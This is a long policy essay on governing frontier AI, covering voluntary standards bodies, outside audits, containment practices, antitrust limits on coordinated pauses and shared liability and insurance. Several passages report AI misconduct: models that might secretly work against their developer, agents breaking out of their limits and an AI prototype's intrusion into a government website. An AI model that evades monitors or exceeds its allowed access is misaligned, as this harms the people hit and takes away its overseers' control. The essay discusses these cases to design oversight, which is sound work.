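King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared pollution from thousands of American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Members of the industry's self-regulation scheme improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because a firm can benefit from the scheme's reputation without doing the expensive work.

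By contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that taking part in Responsible Care cut a plant's accidents by about two-thirds. The true effect could be much smaller, because firms chose whether to join and the economists had to correct for that statistically. But both results make sense if voluntary rules mainly help firms do what is already in their interest, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own staff, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

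A voluntary AI standard could therefore help firms protect their own customers by spreading good methods. Sanctions matter most when the harm falls on third parties, as it did on Hugging Face in July.

### What AI firms have agreed to so far

Firms and governments announced or proposed at least five arrangements for AI in 2026. The table shows how each stood in December.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who can punish a firm that ignores it | What it could lower |
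|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (September) | Six American companies | Nobody | Failure rate, damage |
| Incident practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA (October) | Any firm that wishes | Nobody directly, though courts may use them as a benchmark | Failure rate and damage during training and testing |
| Paris call (November) | A few governments and about ten companies | Nobody | Mainly damage |
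| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided | Failure rate, and speed if tests delay a release |
| Amodei's three steps (proposed in September) | Anthropic and OpenAI, for the first step only | Nobody for the first step, undecided for the others | Speed, through the second and third steps |

None of these arrangements limits exposure, except while a test delays a release, and no regulator can yet use them to penalise a firm for missing the break-even condition.

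### A standards body run by the industry

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the first version of the standards authority in July. Firms would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Taking part would be voluntary at first and would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

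Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, but the law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong. FINRA can fine or expel members, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that the three companies want to launch the standards body by early 2027 without government oversight. They had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The plan set out no enforcement powers, and without a law requiring membership, a firm that fails a test could leave.

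The authority might still do useful work. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) that the authority would turn the companies' earlier promises into specific standards, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for outside auditors. The planners were still discussing whether the authority should test models itself, as a centre in the Commerce Department does now.

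Critics fear that the largest firms would write the rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American firms of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to those firms writing them.

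His worry is plausible because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Certification that costs $20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue at a firm earning $50 billion, but 20% at a start-up earning $100 million. The founders could also make the opposite mistake and set a standard so low that their own models always pass.

Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. Its experts would let AI firms pay for shared testing equipment, but use only non-industry money to decide what counts as safe. This would weaken the firms' influence over the standard without leaving taxpayers to buy all the computers. FINRA reduces industry influence by requiring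 its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, though the Council's experts warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest too.

An independent body with early access to every leading model would still attract spies. It would also have to certify systems that keep changing after they are tested, in a field with no settled way to measure danger. Thirty days of tests could find common faults but would provide little evidence about failures that occur once in a billion uses.

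### Outside auditors under the White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord has four layers, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems.

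These are sensible arrangements for finding faults before they cause harm, and they would lower the failure rate if companies acted on the findings. But each company supervises its own compliance, and the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. INPO's grades were effective because every chief executive could see how his plants compared with the others. Six auditors using six methods could not produce a ranking like that. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might eventually fix this.

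The government has partly followed up. Officials from its AI task force met the signatories and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

In November OpenAI cited the accord when it gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems. ITPro describes their tasks:

| Evaluator | What it will examine |
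|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find faults |

This goes further than the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, in which METR and Redwood agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR can now examine the monitoring itself during training. But OpenAI chose its inspectors and decides what access each one needs. It announced the agreements in the same week that California sued it. An inspector who depends on the firm's goodwill may hesitate to publish something that would end the arrangement.

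AI firms have also tried something closer to INPO's peer visits. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, though only on models already released. Business Standard reports that Elon Musk has suggested developers give competitors access to models before release so that they can look for security risks. Rivals have the expertise and an incentive to be critical, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate faults or copy what they see, so a firm would probably want a neutral organisation to run the exchange.

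### Shared practices and shared weaknesses

The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October deal with the narrower problem of training and testing agents without losing control of them. According to the National Law Review, the agencies advise firms to expect agents to find and exploit badly configured systems. They say a firm should give each agent only the access it needs, route its internet traffic through a monitored gateway and plant "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent goes outside its limits. Training or testing should start only when the firm's leaders are satisfied with the risk.

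If something goes wrong, the firm should shut down the agent automatically and pause similar ones. Before restarting, it should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Many of these steps would probably have reduced the damage at Hugging Face. They also slow development a little, because a firm cannot resume a run until it has tested its containment.

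The agencies have not made these practices compulsory, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a firm acted reasonably. A victim's lawyer could then ask in court why the firm had no automatic shutdown when the government had recommended one. This gives the voluntary guidance some force, but only if someone is harmed seriously enough to sue.

Common standards create a danger if every firm meets them with the same product. Suppose five firms each buy a different monitor, and a new trick has a 10% chance of fooling each one independently. A standard then moves all five firms to a single monitor that the trick has only a 2% chance of fooling.

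| | Five different monitors | One shared monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of firms fooled | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the trick fools all five | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 |

The standard cuts the average number of failures by 80% but makes it 2,000 times as likely that every firm fails. The real difference would be smaller, because models from different companies already tend to share weaknesses. Still, a standard that specifies results is safer than one that specifies a tool. A rule could require monitors to catch 98% of attacks in a test but let firms build their monitors in different ways. The agencies similarly suggest that a firm investigating an incident check key facts using models from outside the family that caused it.

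### The Paris call and those who stayed out

France led an international declaration in November, the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit lists Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands among its backers, along with ten companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Global News adds Japan and Microsoft. Cohere, Gomez's company, joined two of the firms behind the alleged cartel in backing a declaration that governments had helped to write. This suggests that his objection really was about who sets the rules.

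The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of serious incidents and shut down systems that go wrong. Signatories will also work towards a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that outsiders can compare models. Early warnings and shutdowns mostly limit damage after a failure has begun.

The declaration is not binding, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but it would never work without regulators to follow up. The governments of the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

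How much it matters that some companies stay out of an agreement depends on the safeguard. If an inspection helps OpenAI find a flaw, the public is safer even if Meta has no inspectors. Outsiders can more easily undermine a delay, because they may use the time to catch up. A partial agreement can therefore be useful for testing and warnings even if it does little to slow the industry.

A warning also does little good if nobody has decided what to do when it arrives. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI firms plan mostly for prevention and neglect to prepare for when it fails. Other fields have worked out some of their response in advance. International health rules require countries to report certain dangers within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying accidents.

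Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI firms, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would file plans for specified emergencies, each naming the trigger, the response and the resources set aside for it. For example, an AI firm might promise to suspend all copies of an agent if one attacked a power company, and the power company could then plan around that promise. A firm might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. Nobody has tried such a registry for AI, and Mengesha expects firms to resist because vague plans give managers more discretion. But the registry would address a weakness in the other arrangements, which mostly leave the response to the firm where the incident began.

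### Antitrust law

American competition law could make some of this cooperation illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks courts would probably allow most joint safety work by AI labs, such as testing one another's models or sharing incident reports. A coordinated pause is harder to defend, because a promise to develop or release fewer models looks like a restriction on output. He examines four versions of a pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023.

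| Version | Why a firm pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | It decides to, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because the firms have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | It has a contract with its rivals | High, because a court may treat the contract as automatically illegal |
| Shared auditor | The auditor reports that some firm's model has failed a test | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
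| Legal requirement | A law or regulation tells it to | None |

Legal uncertainty can deter even lawful cooperation between companies. Private companies and state attorneys general can bring antitrust cases, so a firm could still be sued even if the federal government chose not to act. The federal antitrust agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

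Felstead suggests several remedies. A firm can already ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned collaboration. Congress could exempt the exchange of information about AI risks, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. It could also amend a 1993 law that protects joint research so that the law covers temporary, reviewable pauses tied to a specific danger. These changes seem feasible without giving firms a general licence to cooperate.

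A broad antitrust exemption would be unwise, because a pause can protect firms' profits as well as the public. In the earlier two-firm example, both firms expected to earn more when both had to test. Firms might therefore agree to a longer delay than safety required, or use meetings about safety to learn a rival's release dates. Antitrust law is a good reason to have a public authority decide when a pause begins and ends, but a much weaker reason to object to common tests.

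### Proposals to slow down

On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow improvements in frontier models whenever safeguards cannot keep up. The first of his three steps is to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second is common standards, so that American firms have less incentive to undercut one another on safety. The third is international agreement, which at its strongest could include a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors.

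Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to the first step. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but they could make a slowdown easier to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy undermines restraint. An evaluator inside both companies could reduce that secrecy by confirming that neither was breaking an agreement, without revealing how their AI models work.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially, if firms used the time to improve alignment, security and testing. Whether he is right depends on how safety research progresses. In a hypothetical example, each new generation of models could do four times as much harm per use as the one before if its tendency to misbehave stayed the same, while safety research halves that tendency every year.

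| Time between generations | New generations in two years | Growth in possible harm | Risk per use after two years of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 256 times | 64 times the starting level |
| 1 year | 2 | 16 times | 4 times the starting level |
| 2 years | 1 | 4 times | Unchanged |

The slowest pace meets the break-even condition if use stays level, even though safety research is no faster than in the other rows. But if researchers learn only by studying each new generation, and learn enough from each one to halve the tendency, risk doubles with every generation however long the firms wait. A delay would then postpone the danger without reducing it.

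This helps explain why Amodei changed his mind. He saw little point in slowing down when others proposed it in 2023, because models were then too weak to act coherently as agents or to carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He now believes that today's models provide much more evidence about how AI fails, so researchers would have something to study during a delay. This argument is reasonable, and the incidents of 2026 support it. It is less certain that lessons from today's models will apply to those that reach "critical levels".

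A slowdown also needs a clear trigger. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they do not know how much is needed, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed. AI firms may likewise fail to act together if each has a different idea of what counts as critical.

Enforcement would be difficult too. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre more easily than they can track the methods that make each chip more productive. A limit on training compute would therefore slow progress without fully controlling it, and would give firms more reason to look for efficient methods that the limit did not cover. Delaying a release is easier to verify, but it does not limit a model's use inside the firm, where Anthropic expects the greater danger.

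### Why the US administration refuses

Trump has called warnings about AI risks "hoaxes", and later in September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The main argument against slowing down is competition with China. Business Standard notes that Washington sees leadership in AI as strategically important. If American firms slowed and Chinese firms did not, dangerous models might arrive almost as soon, but from developers over whom the United States has less influence. Slowing down would also delay any medicines, software defences and economic growth that better models might bring.

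Some opponents of a slowdown dispute the danger. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said the idea that AI could destroy humanity was not "grounded on science". A slowdown would make Nvidia's chips less valuable, and the leading AI firms might benefit from rules that hold back their competitors, but neither interest shows who is right. Huang is right that nobody has measured the chance of AI destroying humanity. However, a serious event as defined here is far smaller than extinction, and limits on pace might be worthwhile even if extinction were impossible.

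The argument about China is stronger against a long American pause than a short one. If American firms were nine months ahead, a three-month delay would leave them six months ahead, but a two-year delay would lose the lead unless China agreed to slow down too. The argument is also weak against inspections that take a few days, and the administration itself accepted outside audits in the September accord.

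### Whether only governments can do this

Only a government can bind a firm that refuses to join, protect a pause from antitrust lawsuits or sign a treaty with China. Bhardwaj agrees that private rules need public authority behind them, but thinks governments lack the technical skill and speed to oversee frontier AI alone. The nuclear industry's experience supports combining private and public oversight, since INPO's visiting experts could judge how well a control room worked and the regulator had the power to close the plant.

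Australia has chosen a similar combination. In November it announced plans for mandatory rules and a new regulator, which would draw on the technical expertise of its AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says the proposed rules would require frontier firms to maintain security controls throughout development, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, with "significant penalties" for those that did not. The government has yet to decide which firms to cover, how large the penalties will be or when the rules will start.

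The plan followed an OpenAI prototype's intrusion into an Australian government health website in June. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The prototype was still in training, so rules covering only products sold in Australia would not have applied to it. Australia could regulate what firms do elsewhere by making its rules a condition of doing business in the country. A firm might give up the Australian market rather than comply, but avoiding the rules this way would be harder if many countries adopted similar ones.

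Some American states have also moved beyond voluntary promises. Tam, in *United States*, cites Illinois, which will require annual independent audits from 2028. He also notes several bipartisan proposals in Congress, including some for independent audits and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each renewed their calls for tighter rules on November 30, citing their own recent decisions to hold back models. The elections earlier that month may have improved the chances of a federal law. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so a law limiting the pace of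 AI would still need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

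## Shared liability and insurance

A law on damages could leave the pace of development to the firms but make them pay for more of the harm they cause. Ordinary liability already makes firms pay for small harms. It works less well for the largest ones, because the damages can exceed a firm's assets.

### When a firm cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in 1986 and called it the *judgment-proof problem*. A firm is judgment-proof if its assets would not cover the damages a court could order it to pay. Harm beyond the value of its assets costs its owners nothing, so they have no financial reason to prevent it.

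Suppose an AI firm worth $100 billion has a 1% chance this year of causing a $1 trillion loss. A safeguard that halves this chance reduces the expected harm by $5 billion. But the owners can lose only $100 billion, so the safeguard is worth $500 million to them, and they would refuse to pay $2 billion for it. A safeguard that instead cut the possible loss from $1 trillion to $200 billion would reduce the expected harm by $8 billion, but the owners would gain nothing because the firm would still go bankrupt.

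This example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took reasonable care pays nothing. If the safeguard counted as reasonable care, buying it would eliminate the owners' 1% chance of losing $100 billion, so they would pay up to $1 billion for it, which is still far below $5 billion.

A larger firm has more to lose, which should make it more careful, but its models may also be able to do more harm.

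| Firm's value | Possible loss | Share the owners bear | Worth of halving a 1% risk, to everyone | Worth to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 10% | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $500 billion | $1 trillion | 50% | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $500 billion | $5 trillion | 10% | $25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $500 billion | $10 trillion | 5% | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |

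The owners' share rises only if the firm's value grows faster than the harm it could do. In the third row both have grown fivefold, so the share is back at 10%, but the gap between the last two columns has widened from $4.5 billion to $22.5 billion.

The evidence for the effect among small firms is good. The economist Judson Boomhower studied Texas oil and gas producers after the state made them post bonds or buy insurance against environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market at once, mostly small firms with worse environmental records, and pollution fell. The largest fifth of producers did not change their output, presumably because they could already pay for the damage they might do.

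The largest AI firms may be in a similar position for all but the worst events. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 paper by Cristian Trout, assesses which firms could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases. The paper's figures, from mid-2025, put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was earning about $67 billion a year, so it would be much more likely to survive such a bill.

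Trout concludes that the race for market share distorts the leading firms' decisions more than the limit on what they can pay does. That seems right for a $20 billion loss, but a $1 trillion loss would exceed the net assets of every company he considers.

Victims may also collect less than the owners lose, because much of a young AI firm's value lies in its software, its reputation and staff who can leave for a competitor. After a disaster, the owners might lose all $100 billion, but a court might be able to recover only a fraction of that for the victims.

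### What insurers will cover

Insurance could fill part of this gap, but in late 2026 firms could not buy enough of it. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times. That is a twentieth of the $1 billion in damage that makes an event serious. Insurers who specialise in AI think the biggest firms' potential liabilities run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says those firms would gladly buy billions of dollars in cover, but that it doesn't exist.

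Lewin-Smith sells this kind of insurance, but the buyers describe the same shortage. Anthropic warned in its October filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review. This is plausible, since American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses, according to Trout's paper. A single $1 trillion claim would use up nearly all of that money, which insurers also need for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

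Most of the AI risk that insurers carry, over 90% according to the broker Aon, is "silent", meaning that ordinary business policies neither include nor exclude it. Insurers are now preparing to exclude it. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer can file an exclusion without using it, and few policies contained one by then. But the filings would let insurers withdraw quickly after a bad year.

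Policies written specifically for AI also have gaps. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out almost any frontier model.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to go elsewhere. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Marsh has a financial interest in opposing exclusions. It may be right about ordinary mistakes by office software, but insurers have better reasons to be wary of losses that hit thousands of customers at once.

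### Why a shared model breaks the pool

Insurance works by pooling risks that are mostly independent. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million because of an AI agent. On average, ten will claim each year, for a total of $100 million. If the losses are independent, an insurer holding $200 million can pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years. If all 1,000 businesses rely on one model and the losses come from a single fault that hits them all, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion.

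Less extreme correlation causes trouble too. If the standard deviation of one customer's loss is σ, and any two customers' losses have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss across n customers is

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

If the correlation between customers' losses, ρ, is zero, the standard deviation of the average loss per customer shrinks towards zero as the insurer adds customers. If ρ is positive, it never falls below σ√ρ, where σ is the standard deviation of one customer's loss, about $1 million in the example.

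| Customers | Standard deviation per customer, independent losses | With a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $330,000 |
| 1,000 | $30,000 | $318,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $316,000 |

If customers' losses are independent, an insurer that grows from 100 customers to 10,000 cuts its uncertainty per customer by 90%. If the losses have a correlation of only 0.1, the same growth cuts that uncertainty by about 4%. Growth then makes the insurer hardly any safer, and it has to hold far more money in reserve or charge much more.

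*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three model providers account for over 80% of business deployments. It advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the model provider. This would protect insurers when a single failure affects many businesses at once, but those businesses would have to bear the losses themselves.

Insurers have coped with some correlated losses. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 cents in claims for each dollar of premium that year. Their policies limited or excluded the worst scenarios. Insurers did much worse after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which took them by surprise, and they withdrew terrorism cover. Trout and colleagues say this froze construction and grounded aircraft, and they think an AI catastrophe with $100 billion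 in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers reacted the same way.

Even so, they believe cover worth billions of dollars could be available for businesses using AI agents by 2030, if insurers share data and agree on standards. For the most extreme risks, they look to other arrangements, including government guarantees and a fund owned by the AI firms.

### How nuclear operators share the bill

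American nuclear operators already have a system for sharing very large losses. It grew out of the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, when private insurers would not offer enough cover for an industry with almost no accident record. At first the federal government backed the private insurance, and in 1975 Congress required reactor owners to share losses. A reactor's owner is liable for all the damages a court awards to the public, and after a severe release of radioactive material it must give up most of its legal defences. The money to pay those damages comes in layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes.

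| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The plant's own insurers | Up to $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares per reactor | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% of the second layer, or about $0.75 billion |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts | Undecided |

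Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, so the legal term for these payments is retrospective premiums. An accident costing $10 billion would use up the plant's own insurance and leave $9.5 billion for all owners to share, or $100 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion even if the accident happened at another company's plant. This gives large owners a strong financial reason to support the industry's peer inspections.

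The act does much less to discipline the company that has the accident. If that company owns one reactor, it pays $100 million, about 1% of the damage, and every other owner of one reactor pays the same. It would also lose the plant and face the regulator, and those threats probably matter more to its managers than the payment.

The second layer is untested because no accident has used up the first. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal fees. The first layer paid out quickly there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes insurers giving families who had left their homes money for living expenses. Victims of a larger accident might wait longer, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. At that rate, the full second layer would take more than six years to pay out.

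Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry from paying in full for its worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares it with the Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims are assured of money they might not get by suing a bankrupt utility.

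Whether a capped pool leaves victims better off depends on how much the firm could have paid without the cap. If a utility worth $5 billion causes $15 billion of damage, the victims are much better off with the pool. But if an AI firm worth $500 billion caused $100 billion of damage, it could pay in full, and victims would lose $83.7 billion under a $16.3 billion cap. A cap set when firms are small therefore becomes a larger subsidy as they grow, unless the cap rises too.

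Congress accepted the liability cap in the 1950s because it doubted that anyone would build commercial reactors without one. AI firms have raised enormous sums without a cap, so that argument is much weaker for them. Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry have nonetheless called for a government backstop.

### Making AI firms cover one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025, published by Lawfare) proposes a version of the second layer for AI. If a frontier firm caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier firms would have to cover the rest, the *residual liability*. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, modelled this on the funds through which American insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer.

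Riskier firms would owe a larger share of any loss that the liable firm could not cover. Suppose a firm is liable for a $150 billion loss but can pay only $100 billion, so four other firms must cover the remaining $50 billion. If a formula scores their riskiness at 4, 3, 2 and 1, and they pay in proportion to their scores, they owe $20 billion, $15 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion. The riskiest of the four would have owed only $12.5 billion if it had halved its score beforehand, so it has a reason to become safer.

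How well that reward works depends on the formula for what each firm pays. Friedman suggests using training compute, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI products, which measure a firm's size better than how careful it is. A firm would get no discount for spending $1 billion on better monitoring, and it would pay more if it doubled its sales without adding any danger. Adding results from independent tests would help, though it would also give firms more reason to train their models to pass those tests.

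The scheme's main attraction is that it would give firms a reason to watch each other. Suppose there are five equal firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that leaves $50 billion unpaid. If one firm had such a disaster, the other four would owe $12.5 billion each, so that firm's risk costs each of them an average of $125 million a year. Inspections that halved the risk would save each of the four $62.5 million a year, or $250 million in total.

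If the programme costs $100 million, it is clearly worth buying, but no firm would buy it alone because each would rather let the others pay. A mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, might solve this problem. Friedman suggests that firms could form one to protect themselves against each other's bills, and that less risky members could contribute less while those that adopt extra safeguards could get more cover. Many of the largest American law firms already insure themselves this way, although they compete for clients. A mutual could also charge all its members for inspections and deny cover to any firm that refused them.

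Watching a rival also requires information that the rival may not want to share. A firm with a serious fault would have more reason to hide it if disclosure raised its contributions. Shared liability might even unite the industry against victims, because every firm that had to help pay for a disaster would benefit if a court ruled that nobody was liable.

An insurer's terms can have a similar effect inside a firm. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurance could strengthen the September accord. According to Hindustan Times, an insurer might refuse to cover executives for lawsuits over a safety problem that staff had already reported internally. Executives would then have more reason to fix reported problems, but they might also prefer not to be told about them.

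Pooling can also create *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay for the consequences. Friedman's simplest remedy is that the other firms pay nothing until the responsible firm has paid all it can. Its owners still lose everything, so the pool doesn't change their own incentive to be careful. Any improvement has to come from pressure by the other firms.

Friedman is tempted to relax this rule, because bankruptcy might destroy a firm on the verge of an important safety discovery or let a less careful competitor buy its technology. The pool might instead step in once damages passed a fixed sum. For the $100 billion firm in the first example, a $20 billion threshold would mean that halving its 1% risk was worth $100 million instead of $500 million. Friedman would partly offset this weaker incentive by treating the pool's payment as a loan. Still, every large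 AI firm would have an incentive to claim that it was too important to fail.

The scheme may also reduce racing less than Friedman hopes. In the earlier example of two firms competing for a $100 billion market, a disaster destroyed the market for both, yet each still did better by skipping its tests. Each would run them only if it expected a disaster to bring a further bill of more than $655 billion, which neither could pay. A smaller bill could be enough to make firms test where skipping tests gives less of an advantage or adds more danger.

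A large enough loss would also exceed what the pool could pay. If five firms worth $100 billion each had to pay for a $1 trillion disaster, victims could recover at most half of it, and all five firms would be bankrupt, including the careful ones. Victims would actually recover less, because investors would probably lower their valuations of the whole industry just when the firms had to pay. A workable scheme would therefore need to limit each firm's contribution, which reopens the argument over caps.

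Friedman acknowledges that sharing liability depends on the underlying law. If courts rarely hold AI firms liable, there is no residual liability to share.

### When insurance makes firms safer

Trout's paper focuses more on what insurers do before an accident. They can inspect a firm, charge it more if it is careless, require particular safeguards or refuse to cover it. Insurance reduces harm overall if these measures outweigh the moral hazard it creates.

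*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurance is most likely to work as regulation for rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than the firm's customers. A firm already has commercial reasons to avoid harming customers, so an insurer has less to add. Insurers also try harder to reduce risk when they hold a few very large policies, specialise in one industry and don't have to worry that a competitor will copy their safety research. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells nuclear liability cover, meets all these conditions. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and sets each premium partly on what the engineers find.

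Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance tends to reduce harm from large spills and leaking storage tanks, but sometimes increases harm from frequent small pollution. The paper predicts the worst results from public compensation funds with a flat charge, such as the American oil-spill fund, which collects the same tax on each barrel from careful and careless companies. Price-Anderson's second layer has the same weakness because its shares are equal.

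Trout argues that AI firms are unlikely to buy deep catastrophe cover voluntarily, so governments would have to require it. He compares a weak requirement with a stronger one.

| | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses using AI | A few frontier firms |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Specified catastrophes |
| Amount | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
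| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Barred |
| Insuring through the firm's own subsidiary | Allowed | Barred |

Under the weak version, the largest firms would insure themselves, and other insurers would exclude the worst risks from their coverage. Under the stronger one, ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell coverage, so the AI firms would have to form a mutual insurer. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint association, which would raise premiums.

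Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, compared with about 0.2% for a nuclear site with one reactor. Even at 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Anthropic's recent revenue. A premium that small would barely slow a leading firm down, so most of the benefit would have to come from inspections and policy conditions.

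Those conditions require someone who can tell a safe AI firm from a dangerous one. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers can do this, because cyber insurers have struggled to judge even ordinary computer security. Trout concedes that insurers may have to set premiums by crude measures such as the scale of a firm's operations. Such premiums would make growth more expensive without rewarding care, so they might limit exposure but would do little to lower the failure rate.

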